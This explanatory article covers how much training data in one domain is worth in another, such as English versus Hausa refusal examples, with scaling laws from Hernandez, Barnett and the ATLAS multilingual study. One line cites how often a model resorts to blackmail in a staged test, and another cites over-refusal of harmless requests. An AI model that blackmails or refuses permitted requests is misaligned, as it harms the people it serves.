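# How much alignment data in one domain is worth in another

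## What it means for data in one domain to be worth data in another

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from examples. Training on one kind of example often changes how a model handles another kind, an effect researchers call transfer. Developers depend on transfer when they train models to behave safely, because they have many safety examples for some settings, such as English chat, but very few for others, such as less common languages or software agents that act on their own.

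Suppose a developer has 100,000 English examples of a model refusing a harmful request but only 200 in Hausa, a language that tens of millions of people speak, mostly in Nigeria and Niger. The model still complies with too many harmful requests in Hausa. The developer can afford one more round of data collection and must choose between Hausa examples, which are expensive because they require skilled speakers, and English examples, which are cheap. English examples are the better purchase if training on them also improves refusals in Hausa substantially, but if it barely does, even another 100,000 won't make a difference that Hausa speakers notice. To choose, the developer needs to estimate how many English examples would improve the model's refusals in Hausa as much as one Hausa example would.

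The imbalance in this story is realistic. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey of 144 safety datasets, 113 of which were exclusively in English. One of the first Hausa safety datasets appeared only in October 2026, with *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026). Its 10,000 prompts come from an existing safety dataset. People corrected the Hausa in 3,000 of the examples, and the other 7,000 are machine translations.

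### How a model gets its safety training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in billions or trillions of pieces of text. This gives it broad knowledge of language and the world, but does not make it reliably help people or refuse dangerous requests.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. To make the model safer, they include both ordinary prompts paired with ordinary answers and harmful prompts paired with refusals, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes. The training objective is the same for both.

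In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and receives a score for each. The score may come from human judgements or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines safety fine-tuning as training a pretrained model on additional data to make it safer, so the term covers any of this later training done for safety. The developer's 100,000 English refusals are safety fine-tuning data for SFT.

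### Loss, scaling laws and behaviour

A developer needs a way to measure how much data helped before saying that one batch helped as much as another. Researchers have used two quite different kinds of measure.

Loss is the older of the two measures. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually comes next, the cross-entropy penalty is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, 0.5 gives about 0.69, and 0.01 gives about 4.61. The loss on a body of text is the average penalty per token, so lower is better.

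Loss is popular with researchers because it falls so regularly as training data grows. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that kind of regularity. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, write the law for data as

L(D) = E + B · D^(−β)

where D is the amount of data, E is a floor that more data cannot remove, and B and β are numbers that researchers fit to their measurements. The second term is a power law: multiplying D by a fixed factor always shrinks the term by a fixed factor. Take invented values of E = 1.5, B = 20 and β = 0.5. With 100 units of data the loss is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. With 400 units it is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, and with 1,600 it is 2.0. Each fourfold increase in data halves what remains above the floor, so the first few hundred units buy far more than the next thousand.

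Real language models usually improve more slowly than that. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a data exponent of about 0.095 and no floor. At that exponent, doubling the data reduces the loss by about 6%.

A scaling law can be used to calculate how much data would produce a given loss, without training a model on that amount. Say a model trained on some mixture of data reaches a loss of 2.5 on Hausa text, and the invented formula above describes training on Hausa alone. Solving 2.5 = 1.5 + 20 · D^(−0.5) gives D = 400, so the mixture did as well as 400 units of Hausa. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Barnett, 2024) calculates an equivalent amount of data in the same way, by setting two losses equal and solving for the data. A transfer scaling law extends the idea to two kinds of data by predicting the result in one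 setting from the amounts of data in both.

Ultimately, though, the developer cares about whether the model helps a Hausa speaker who asks how to hurt somebody, not about loss. A behavioural target is a measured rate of what a model does, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses or how often it resorts to blackmail in a staged test. This rate comes from counting outcomes, so it has sampling error. With 500 test prompts and a true violation rate of 10%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. Even an error that small has a large effect when somebody converts the rate into a number of examples.

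### The exchange rate

Call the setting that the training data comes from the source domain, and the setting of the test the target domain. For the developer these are English and Hausa. Now take a model trained on m target examples and add n source examples. Find the number x such that m + x target examples, with no source data at all, would have given the same result on the same test. The source data is then worth x target examples, and the exchange rate is x/n. In symbols, if R(n, m) is the result after training on n source and m target examples, x is the solution of

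R(n, m) = R(0, m + x).

The starting model, its size, the training method and the test all have to stay fixed. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues introduced the name "effective data transferred" for x in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), a study of English text and Python code.

The rate can be positive, zero or negative. If it is above one, a source example helps more than a target example. If it is between zero and one, a source example helps, but less than a target example. If it is negative, the source data has made the model worse in the target domain, as removing target examples would. Sometimes x does not exist, because the combined data gets a better result than any amount of target data could, or a worse result than the model's starting point. In those cases, only a bound can be reported.

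The rate also depends on the unit. If the average Hausa example is 250 tokens long and the average English example is 100, a rate of 0.05 per example equals 0.125 per token. The per-example rate is the useful one for a developer who pays by the example.

In an invented example, the measure is the violation rate, the share of harmful Hausa requests that the model fulfils. Training on Hausa examples alone gives a dose-response curve of 20% violations with no examples, 10% with 100, and 5% with 400. A second copy of the same starting model, trained on 2,000 English examples and no Hausa, has a violation rate of 10% on the Hausa test. Training on 100 Hausa examples gives the same rate, so the 2,000 English examples are worth 100 Hausa ones, and the exchange rate is 100/2,000 = 0.05.

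The comparison runs horizontally across the graph, measuring how much data each route needs to reach the same level of performance. Le Scao and Rush (2021) used the same method in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* to measure the value of a written task description rather than of data. They compared models fine-tuned with and without the description, and took the horizontal gap between the two learning curves as its worth in training examples.

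Horizontal readings are sensitive to small errors in the violation rate where the curve is flat. If straight lines join the three invented points, one percentage point of violations corresponds to 10 Hausa examples between 0 and 100 examples, and to 60 between 100 and 400. On a 500-prompt test, one standard error either way puts the English-trained model's 10% between 8.7% and 11.3%, so the English data could be worth anything from 87 to 178 Hausa examples. That range ignores any error in the Hausa curve.

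The table adds three more invented results to the first. The fourth column, read off the straight lines, gives the amount of Hausa data that alone would have produced the same violation rate.

| English examples (n) | Hausa examples (m) | Violations | Same result from Hausa alone | Worth (x) | Rate (x/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 9% | 160 | 160 | 0.04 |
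| 2,000 | 100 | 9.5% | 130 | 30 | 0.015 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 6% | 340 | −60 | −0.03 |

### Why a single rate is not enough

An exchange rate of 0.05 can't safely be multiplied by any amount of data. The developer's 100,000 English examples, for instance, are almost certainly not worth 5,000 Hausa ones.

But 0.05 is an average over the first 2,000 English examples. The next 2,000, in the table's second row, raise the worth from 100 to 160 Hausa examples, so their marginal rate is 60/2,000 = 0.03. Further batches may add nothing. If English training could never push Hausa violations below 9%, all 100,000 English examples would be worth just 160 Hausa ones, an average rate of 0.0016.

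Only the marginal rate matters when deciding what to collect next. Buying more English examples is better than buying more Hausa ones when the English price divided by the Hausa price is below that rate. If the rate is 0.03, an English example must cost less than 3% as much as a Hausa one. Barnett sets up a similar budget problem, with one price for a pretraining step and another for a fine-tuning example, and looks for the cheapest combination.

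How much the English data is worth also depends on how much Hausa data the developer already has. In the invented numbers, 2,000 English examples are worth 100 Hausa examples to a developer who has none, 30 to one who has 100, and minus 60 to one who has 400. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* gives a reason to expect a pattern like this.

That 2020 survey argues that extra source data reduces the error from having too few examples, but also pulls the model towards a domain that differs from the target. With little target data, the first effect can be larger. Past a certain amount of target data, the second is always larger, and the best weight for the source data is zero. In the theory, that threshold is lower when the two domains are further apart and higher when the model is more flexible. The theory covers simplified learners and does not give the threshold for a large language model.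 It also leaves out the possibility that a little target data makes source data more useful. A model might need a handful of Hausa examples to apply its English training in Hausa at all, in which case the English data would be worth more to a developer with 50 Hausa examples than to one with none.

The rate also depends on the direction of transfer. Suppose 2,000 English examples are worth 100 Hausa ones on a Hausa test, a rate of 0.05. On an English test, 100 Hausa examples might be worth only 60 English ones, a rate of 0.6 rather than the 20 that inverting 0.05 would give. The rates can differ because the tests, the dose-response curves and the model's starting points in the two languages are different. Hernandez and colleagues accordingly treat the closeness of two domains as directed, so the distance from A to B need not equal the distance from B to A.

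Finally, the rate depends on what the developer measures. Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests (over-refusal), and *Every Sample Counts* (2026) adds a separate constraint to its training method to prevent this. Suppose the 2,000 English examples halve violations in Hausa but also make the model refuse to tell Hausa speakers which medicines are safe for a child. The data then has a positive exchange rate when the developer measures violations and a negative one when the developer measures over-refusal. A refusal rate can also mislead by itself. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* warns that a model may look safe in Hausa because it writes the language too badly to give a harmful answer.

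Plotting violation rates on a logarithmic scale doesn't change x at a single level of performance, because two models with equal rates also have equal log rates. It does change an average of x over many levels, because the scale determines how much each level counts. Le Scao and Rush, who averaged in this way, note that giving more weight to gains near the top of the curve raises the advantage they measure on some tasks and lowers it on others.

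### What counts as a domain

So far the two domains have differed only in language, but "domain" covers at least five things: the topic of the data, its language, the task the model performs, the format (a chat, a document, or a long record of an agent's actions), and the kind of harm at stake. Two datasets can match on some of these and differ on others.

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French, and found no native-language examples about self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. A developer with thousands of Hausa refusals about weapons and fraud could easily overlook that the model would still depend on transfer across kinds of harm when a Hausa speaker mentions suicide. If the developer had English examples about suicide instead, the model would depend on transfer across languages.

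If English refusals about fraud are worth little on a Hausa test about self-harm, the developer cannot tell from the low rate alone whether the change of language or the change of harm is responsible. The developer also cannot safely measure a separate rate for each change and multiply the two. To separate the causes, an experiment has to vary one thing while holding the others fixed. One study of bad advice does this by crossing tasks with topics in twelve combinations.

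## English text and Python code: the first measured exchange rate

In 2021, Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI measured the amount of Python code that English text can replace when a language model learns to predict Python. They chose this pair because text and code overlap a little but are mostly different. Python programs contain English in their comments and function names, and the rest is formal instructions to a computer. The models were tiny by current standards, so the study's numbers are out of date, but researchers still use its method.

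### How they measured it

Some models trained on Python from scratch. Others trained first on 24 billion characters of English web pages, Wikipedia and books, then on Python. A third group trained first on an equal mix of English text and code in other programming languages, such as C, Java and JavaScript, then on Python. Model sizes and amounts of Python data each spanned about four orders of magnitude, and every model trained until its loss on held-out Python stopped improving.

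Suppose a model with 40 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) has only 300,000 characters of Python to train on. To measure how much Python the English text replaces, the researchers trained models of that size from scratch on increasing amounts of Python and plotted the loss. They then fine-tuned the text-pretrained model on the 300,000 characters and found the point on the from-scratch curve with the same loss. That point gives the total amount of Python needed to reach the same loss without pretraining. Subtracting the 300,000 characters used in fine-tuning leaves the effective data transferred, D_T.

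The web text might have contained some Python already, which would make the English look more useful than it was. Without fine-tuning on Python, the larger text-pretrained models predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If stray Python explained all of that, deliberately adding another 0.3% should have doubled the effective amount. But it grew by a factor of 4.5, so Hernandez and colleagues concluded that most of the effect was real transfer.

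The same check suggests that a little target data makes source data more useful. After the addition, the effective amount of Python was about 1.35% of the size of the English text. The added Python made up only 0.3 points of that, so the English was worth about 1.05% of its own size in Python, up from 0.3%.

### The law and a worked example

The fitted law is

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The exponent α sets how quickly the worth of pretraining grows with the amount of Python, β sets how quickly it grows with model size, and k sets the overall level. The last two columns of the table apply each row to the 40-million-parameter model with 300,000 characters of Python.

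| Pretraining data | k | α | β | D_T (characters) | D_T / D_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 142 million | 475 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 | 545 million | 1,800 |

For the first row, 300,000^0.18 is about 9.7 and 40,000,000^0.38 is about 774. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 19,000 gives 142 million characters, about 475 times the amount of Python the model was trained on.

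However, a figure by Hernandez and colleagues labels the same example with a ratio of about 1,000. Rounding in the published coefficients could explain a difference of about 20%, but not a factor of two. The rest probably arises because the law is one fit across all the model sizes and data amounts, while the figure shows the curves for a single model size. A developer who used the law for one model should therefore expect errors of about a factor of two.

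The exchange rate divides the effective data by the source data, which here is English. That gives 142 million over 24 billion, or about 0.006, so a thousand characters of English were worth roughly six characters of Python. The ratio of 475 is much larger because it divides the effective data by the Python used. English pretraining looks so valuable in this example because there was a great deal of English and hardly any Python.

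Because α is small, D_T grows slowly with the amount of Python. Ten times as much Python multiplies D_T by 10^0.18, or about 1.5, so the ratio of D_T to D_F drops from 475 to about 72. Model size has a larger effect. A model ten times larger multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or 2.4, while a similar increase from data alone takes about 100 times as much Python, since 100^0.18 is 2.3.

Hernandez and colleagues interpret a lower α as meaning that the source is closer to the target. If the source data had also been Python, each character of it would have counted as one character of Python, however much Python the model saw later, and α would be zero. Accordingly, the mix containing other programming languages has the lower α. Because β is the same in both rows, they suggest that it depends on the target and the type of model, not on the source.

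They also applied the law to GPT-3, a model about a hundred times larger than those they had trained. They estimated that, with almost no Python data, pretraining on text would be worth 370 million characters of Python, and pretraining on the mix of text and code would be worth 4.1 billion. They called this speculative because they were also extrapolating across five orders of magnitude in the amount of Python.

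Even within the tested range, the law holds only when Python is scarce. "Scaling Laws for Transfer" defines D(N) as the amount of Python that brings a model of size N within about 1% of the loss that unlimited Python would give, and fits the law to cases with at most a tenth of D(N). Above that, the law no longer fit the results, partly because the from-scratch curves are nearly flat there, which makes it hard to read off how much Python gives a particular loss.

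The study's other limits matter more for safety training. It tested transfer only to Python and measured only the loss in predicting Python code. Hernandez and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings would extend to supervised or reinforcement learning, the methods developers use for safety fine-tuning. They did have data for such methods in mind, though. They suggested fine-tuning on 1% and then 10% of an existing dataset before paying for more, and gave human judgements of what makes a good summary as an example of data expensive enough to justify these trial runs.

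### When pretraining hurts

With more than about 100 million characters of Python, models with a million parameters reached a lower loss when trained from scratch than when pretrained. The small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times D(N). In these cases the effective data transferred is negative.

Hernandez and colleagues named this effect ossification, because they thought pretraining can set a model's parameters so firmly that they no longer adapt well to new data. They did not check whether different training settings would prevent it, and they thought large models might well behave differently. Their law can't describe ossification, because it expresses transfer as a product of positive numbers, which is never negative.

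The value of the English text first rises as the model gets more Python, then falls, and for small models eventually becomes negative. Domain adaptation theory predicts the later part of this pattern.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related problem in a larger model, OLMo-1B. This open model has about a billion parameters, and its developers published copies saved during pretraining. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, so the last 700 billion tokens had negative marginal value on those tests. The seven-billion-parameter version showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

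The cause seems to be that the models become fragile, whereas ossified models are too rigid. In controlled experiments with models of 15 to 90 million parameters, Springer and colleagues found that changes of the same size to a model's parameters did more damage the longer it had been pretrained. In both cases, more source data can make later fine-tuning less successful.

### Adding the amount of source data

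The 2021 law includes the amount of Python and the size of the model, but not the amount of English. It gives a value for the whole 24-billion-character corpus but not for the next billion characters, so the exchange rate of 0.006 is an average over the corpus, not a marginal rate.

Barnett, at the research organisation Epoch AI, fitted a law in 2024 that does include the amount of pretraining:

L(p, f) = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

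Here L is the loss on the target data, p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is again the floor. The exponents α and β don't mean what they did in the earlier law. As p grows, A · p^(−α) shrinks towards zero, leaving G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. However long the pretraining, the loss stays at least G · f^(−β) above the floor, and only more fine-tuning data can reduce that amount.

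The formula comes from *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer* by Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021). They pretrained image-recognition networks on computer-generated pictures and fine-tuned them on photographs. More photographs kept reducing the error at a steady power-law rate, whatever the number of synthetic pictures, but the benefit of more synthetic pictures levelled off. They multiplied the two effects and put a plateau inside the pretraining term to fit both patterns.

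If the plateau lies above the error a developer can accept, more synthetic pictures of the same kind won't help, and the developer has to change the pictures or the network. Mikami and colleagues found that larger networks and more varied lighting and backgrounds lowered the plateau, but adding surface textures to the objects raised it. They suspected that the networks had learned to recognise objects by texture instead of shape, which was less useful for real photographs.

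Barnett tested the formula on text with a 2.8-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints. He took 15 checkpoints, from 256 to 143,000 training steps, and fine-tuned each on ten amounts of data from each of five datasets, for a total of 750 runs. The last column of the table, calculated from his fitted coefficients, shows how much extra fine-tuning data would lower the loss as much as doubling pretraining from the final checkpoint.

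| Fine-tuning data | G | β | E | Extra data worth the same as doubling pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.059 | 1.76 | 310% |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.60 | 0.159 | 1.37 | 49% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.126 | 1.37 | 23% |
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.57 | 0.123 | 0.54 | 6% |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 0.228 | 2.68 | 3% |

More pretraining would barely have helped with the fictional encyclopedia. By the final checkpoint, A · p^(−α) had fallen to about 0.05, compared with a G of 2.57. According to the fit, doubling the pretraining by adding about 300 billion tokens is worth only as much as having 6% more encyclopedia text. For mathematics papers, the same 300 billion tokens are worth about three times as much data as the developer already has. That figure is rough, because the 95% interval for the mathematics G runs from 0 to 0.17.

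The cat genome has the second-smallest G, which Barnett attributes to how little of the genome a model can learn to predict. Its high floor, E, also reflects this. Random digits are the extreme case. The best possible loss on them is ln 10, about 2.3 per digit, and a model reaches it as soon as it treats every digit as equally likely, so the gap would be close to zero even if English had taught the model nothing useful about the digits. The genome's small G therefore doesn't show that reading English prepares a model well for genetics. The last column is evidence against that, since more pretraining helps less with the genome than with anything else in the table.

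G is also hard to compare between datasets because it is the excess loss remaining at one unit of fine-tuning data, so its value depends on the unit. Barnett's list of runs gives fine-tuning sizes of 10 to 1,100 tokens, but elsewhere he describes f as a number of data points. His estimate of the total computation fits tokens, since it implies about 13 passes over each dataset if the sizes are in tokens, but only a twentieth of a pass if they are in data points of 256 tokens, the length of text the model read at once. His training settings fit data points better, since each update could combine 250 sequences and a dataset of 1,100 tokens would fill only about four of them.

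If the sizes are really 256-token sequences, converting them to tokens raises the genome's G from 0.55 to 1.94 and the emails' G from 0.60 to 1.44, which reverses their order. The percentages in the last column are the same in either unit.

The two laws also disagree about what happens as target data grows. In Barnett's law, a given amount of extra pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning data by the same factor regardless of how much fine-tuning data there is. In the law from Hernandez and colleagues, the multiplier shrinks steadily as the fine-tuning data grows. Developers with a few hundred target examples or a million would reach quite different conclusions depending on which law they used, and neither study tested its law against the other's data.

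Barnett's law also fails when comparing a pretrained model with one that had no pretraining. With the encyclopedia coefficients, it implies that pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning data by about 4 × 10^16. This absurd number comes from extending the curve back from 256 steps to none, where the formula gives a loss of almost 290, while guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give only 10.8. The formula also can't represent pretraining that hurts, because A · p^(−α) always falls as p grows.

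The checkpoints are another weakness. Springer and colleagues point out that checkpoints saved during a single run are at different stages of the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large each update is. An early checkpoint therefore differs somewhat from a model fully trained on less data. Barnett's checkpoints also came from one run, so some of the effect he attributes to the amount of pretraining in his law may be due to the schedule.

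### What later studies changed

In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), the closest modern equivalent of the 2021 experiment, Luo, Zheng and colleagues found that adding ordinary text made a moderate-sized model worse at code. They trained models of 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on pure code, on 70% code and 30% natural-language text, and on 30% code and 70% text.

The study included 117 training runs for each of the three mixtures. It compared models trained on equal amounts of code, so the mixed models had also trained on extra text. At 0.94 billion parameters, pure code gave the lower loss at every ratio of code to model size, so the added text had a negative exchange rate.

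Text helped small models when they had little code to train on. At 31.6 million parameters, the 70% code mixture stayed ahead until nearly 300 tokens of code per parameter. But the smallest models Luo and colleagues describe training had 200 million parameters, so this result appears to come from extrapolating the fitted curves to smaller models.

Their findings don't necessarily contradict the 2021 ones. Their smallest code budget was 2 billion tokens, thousands of times more than the 300,000 characters in the worked example. The training order also differed, since the 2021 models finished on pure Python, while the mixed models were still training on ordinary text at the end.

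Transfer between programming languages depends on direction. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained each model on 128 billion tokens, either two copies of the same 64 billion tokens of one language or 64 billion tokens from each of two languages. Adding Python improved results in Java and JavaScript. When Python was the target, adding most other languages gave slightly worse results than repeating the Python data. The paper's table and text disagree on several values, so the effect sizes deserve little weight.

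Because Yang and colleagues compare against repeated data, a negative result means only that the other language, such as Rust, was worth less than a second pass over the Python. A negative exchange rate would mean that it did harm. A simple formula for repetition counts each further pass as a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is 0.8, endless repetition is worth five passes over fresh data. However, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss eventually rises as data is repeated.

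The timing of the target data also matters. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) mixed small datasets on chemistry, music and mathematical proofs into pretraining, repeating them 10 to 50 times, instead of saving them for fine-tuning. This reduced the pretraining needed to reach a given result in the domain by a factor of up to 1.75.

The way a model learns from the source also matters. Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, pretrained over 120 models on recordings of heart activity. On datasets from elsewhere, the exponent for pretraining data was up to 16 times higher when models learned from the recordings themselves than when they learned from doctors' labels.

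Other successors have added terms to the laws. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) combines pretraining data, model size and fine-tuning data in a law for images, and finds that pretraining data has the largest effect. *ATLAS* (2025) extends transfer laws to many human languages, and *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the concept of effective data to fine-tuning mixtures.

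Theory now offers a reason why a modest amount of source data may barely change the scaling. Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, studied a simple linear model that learns from source data and then from target data, with a penalty for moving far from what it learned first. With n target examples and n^γ source examples, the source data leaves the best achievable exponent unchanged unless γ exceeds

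γ_c = 1 − δ/(1 + 2s)

Here δ measures how much faster the variation in minor features falls off in the target data than in the source data, and s measures how little those features matter to the correct answer. With δ = 2 and s = 2.5, the threshold is 2/3. A developer with a million target examples would need more than about 10,000 source examples, ignoring constant factors, to improve the exponent. The result assumes that each input has the same correct answer in both domains.

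## Thirty-eight languages: how much one language's text helps another

In 2021 Christina Kim, then in OpenAI's Scholars programme, applied the effective-data method from the Python study to human languages. Kim pretrained small models on English web text, fine-tuned them on German, Spanish or Chinese, and compared them with models trained only on the second language. English pretraining helped most with German, less with Spanish and least with Chinese. Kim attributed this order to how closely each language resembles English. But all the models used a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) made for English. It splits Chinese into many small pieces, which may partly explain the poor result for Chinese.

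In *ATLAS*, a much broader study four years later, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues ran 774 training experiments, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and web text in more than 400 languages. They measured loss in 48 of those languages and fitted a law that predicts loss in one language from all the text a model has trained on. They also built a table of how much each of 38 languages helps or harms each of the others.

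### A law with a weight for each language

The law starts from a standard form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β

N is the number of parameters and E is the floor. The new part is D_eff, the effective data, which converts all the training text into tokens of the target language:

D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τ_i · S(D_i) + τ_other · S(D_other)

Here D_t is the number of target-language tokens, D_i is the number of tokens in a language with its own weight τ_i, and D_other is the number of remaining tokens. As long as no text repeats, τ_i is the exchange rate for language i. If Spanish has a weight of 0.1, 20 billion Spanish tokens count as 2 billion target-language tokens. For each target, Longpre and colleagues gave separate weights to the three languages that most often shared a training mixture with it. This worked better than choosing the languages they expected to help most.

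Many languages have too little text to fill a training run, so the model goes over the same text again. The function S discounts the repeats. If U is the amount of unique text, S(D) equals D up to the end of the first pass, and after that

S(D) = U · [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ]

where λ is another fitted number. Take an invented λ of 0.5 and a language with a billion unique tokens. The second pass is then worth 0.79 billion fresh tokens, four passes together are worth 2.55 billion, and no number of passes is worth more than 3 billion.

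To test the law, the researchers fitted it to some of their runs and used it to predict the rest. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

| What the law counts | R², random data points | R², largest models | R², new language mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target language only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
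| Plus all other languages, with one shared weight | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Plus separate weights for three languages | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Counting the other languages, even without separate weights, is enough to fix the predictions for larger models. It barely improves the predictions for new mixtures, where it scores 0.66, below the 0.70 of an earlier law by He and colleagues that groups languages by family. The separate weights raise the score to 0.82, so a developer predicting the effect of a new mixture needs to know which other languages are in it.

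Constant weights don't fit the study's own measurements well, though, because transfer improved as models grew and worsened as training went on. With constant weights, a language's text counts as much in a small model as in a large one, and its tenth billion tokens count as much as its first until the text starts to repeat.

### Turning a transfer score into an exchange rate

The table of language pairs reports a different quantity, the bilingual transfer score. One model trains on the target language alone for d tokens. Another trains on an even mix of source and target until it reaches the same loss in the target language, which takes T tokens in total. The score is

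s = (2d − T)/d = 2 − T/d

In the main table, d is 42 billion tokens and the models have 2 billion parameters. If the source text had no effect, the mixed model would need 2d tokens, because only half of them are in the target language, and s would be 0. If source tokens helped as much as target tokens, the mixed model would need d tokens, and s would be 1.

Rearranging gives T = (2 − s)d. Half of this is target text and half is source text, so the mixed model used (1 − s/2)d tokens of each. The other model needed d target tokens, which means that the source text replaced d − (1 − s/2)d = (s/2)d of them. Dividing the amount replaced by the amount of source text used gives

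exchange rate = (s/2)d / ((1 − s/2)d) = s/(2 − s)

For example, with a score of 0.2, the mixed model uses 37.8 billion tokens of each language. The 37.8 billion source tokens replace 4.2 billion target tokens, so the exchange rate is 4.2/37.8, or about 0.11.

Most pairs do worse than that. The mean score is −0.23 for languages that share a script, an exchange rate of about −0.10, and −0.39 for languages that don't, a rate of about −0.16. At −0.39, the mixed model needs about 50 billion tokens of target text to match what the other model learned from 42 billion. (Converting every pair first and then averaging would give slightly less negative rates, because the formula is a curve.)

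These conversions require the scores to be on the scale that the formula defines. The main text of *ATLAS* calls the plotted scores "normalized", which probably refers to the division by d rather than to any further rescaling. In the appendix, the researchers rescale only the inputs to a statistical model that estimates missing scores, not the scores themselves.

A bigger problem arises for languages with little text. The dataset has 7.9 billion unique tokens of Hindi, so a model that trains on 42 billion goes over the same text more than five times. The score then compares source text with repeated Hindi text, as in the comparison of programming languages by Yang and colleagues. If a source language helps, the score therefore overstates its exchange rate against new Hindi text.

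Sometimes the mixed model never reaches the other model's loss, so there is no score. *Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the two models' losses after equal amounts of target text. This method always produces a result, but the result is a percentage change in loss, and converting it into an amount of data would require a separate curve.

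### Which languages help which

Longpre and colleagues directly measured only about 6% of the table's 1,444 entries. A footnote gives the number of language pairs measured as 80, while the appendix describes 90, from every combination of ten languages.

To estimate the others, the researchers fine-tuned a multilingual model on one language at a time and recorded how its loss changed in the rest. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict transfer scores from those changes. It reached an R² of 0.85 on measured pairs held back from training.

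That test was easier than the real task. The held-back pairs came from the same ten languages as the training pairs, all of them widely written languages such as English, Chinese and Hindi, and none of them African. An estimate for a language like Hausa would therefore depend on the forest working for languages quite unlike those it was trained on. Because a random forest averages scores in its training data, it also can't predict more help or harm than the most extreme measured pairs showed.

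With that caution, the table has some clear patterns. English is among the five best sources for 19 of the 30 targets in the main figure, followed by French with 16, Spanish with 13 and, less predictably, Hebrew with 11. Closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian or Indonesian and Malay, help each other. Urdu and Pashto have strongly negative scores with every other language.

Pairs of languages tend to score higher when they share a script or a language family, and script makes the larger difference. Longpre and colleagues think this is because languages with the same script can share tokens. An experiment in *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. Two models were trained on text that was half Chinese. The other half was almost entirely Spanish for one model and almost entirely Japanese for the other. Neither language belongs to the same family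 as Chinese, but Japanese uses many Chinese characters. The model trained with Japanese predicted Chinese text much better.

Kim's tokenizer problem could still have explained part of the effect of script. The tokenizer in the 38-language study has about 64,000 tokens to cover more than 400 languages, which leaves few for any one script. von Rad and colleagues checked this by training 39 models of about a billion parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, alone or in pairs with English. Some models used a replica of that tokenizer, and others used tokenizers that divided 64,000 tokens among 20, five or two languages.

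Switching tokenizers made almost no difference, changing transfer by no more than about half a percentage point of loss when averaged over the language pairs. Under all four tokenizer designs, English helped French, had little effect on German, and harmed Arabic and Chinese. The tokenizer therefore probably doesn't explain the harm to Arabic and Chinese, but four pairs are too few to show that script does. Arabic and Chinese also belong to different language families from English, while German and French belong to the same one.

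With the better tokenizers, a sentence and its translation had more similar representations in roughly the first half of the network, but transfer stayed the same. So a developer who found that a model represents English and Hausa requests similarly would still have to test whether English training data helps in Hausa.

Transfer in one direction also poorly predicts transfer in the other. Across the table, the correlation between a pair's two scores is −0.11. French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do most pairs that share both a script and a family, but the two scores for Russian and Vietnamese are far apart. Some of this asymmetry may be an artefact of the estimates, because one of the random forest's four inputs is a difference that changes sign when source and target are swapped.

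Direct measurements do support it for English. In experiments by von Rad and colleagues, adding English raised the loss in the other four languages by an average of 0.55%, while adding one of those languages to English raised the English loss by 2.64%. This asymmetry suits a developer who has plentiful English data but is targeting another language.

### The cost of adding languages

Models that train on more languages tend to get worse at each one, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. To measure it, Longpre and colleagues trained models on equal shares of up to 50 languages and fitted

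L = L_∞ + A · K^φ/N^α + B · K^ψ/D_t^β

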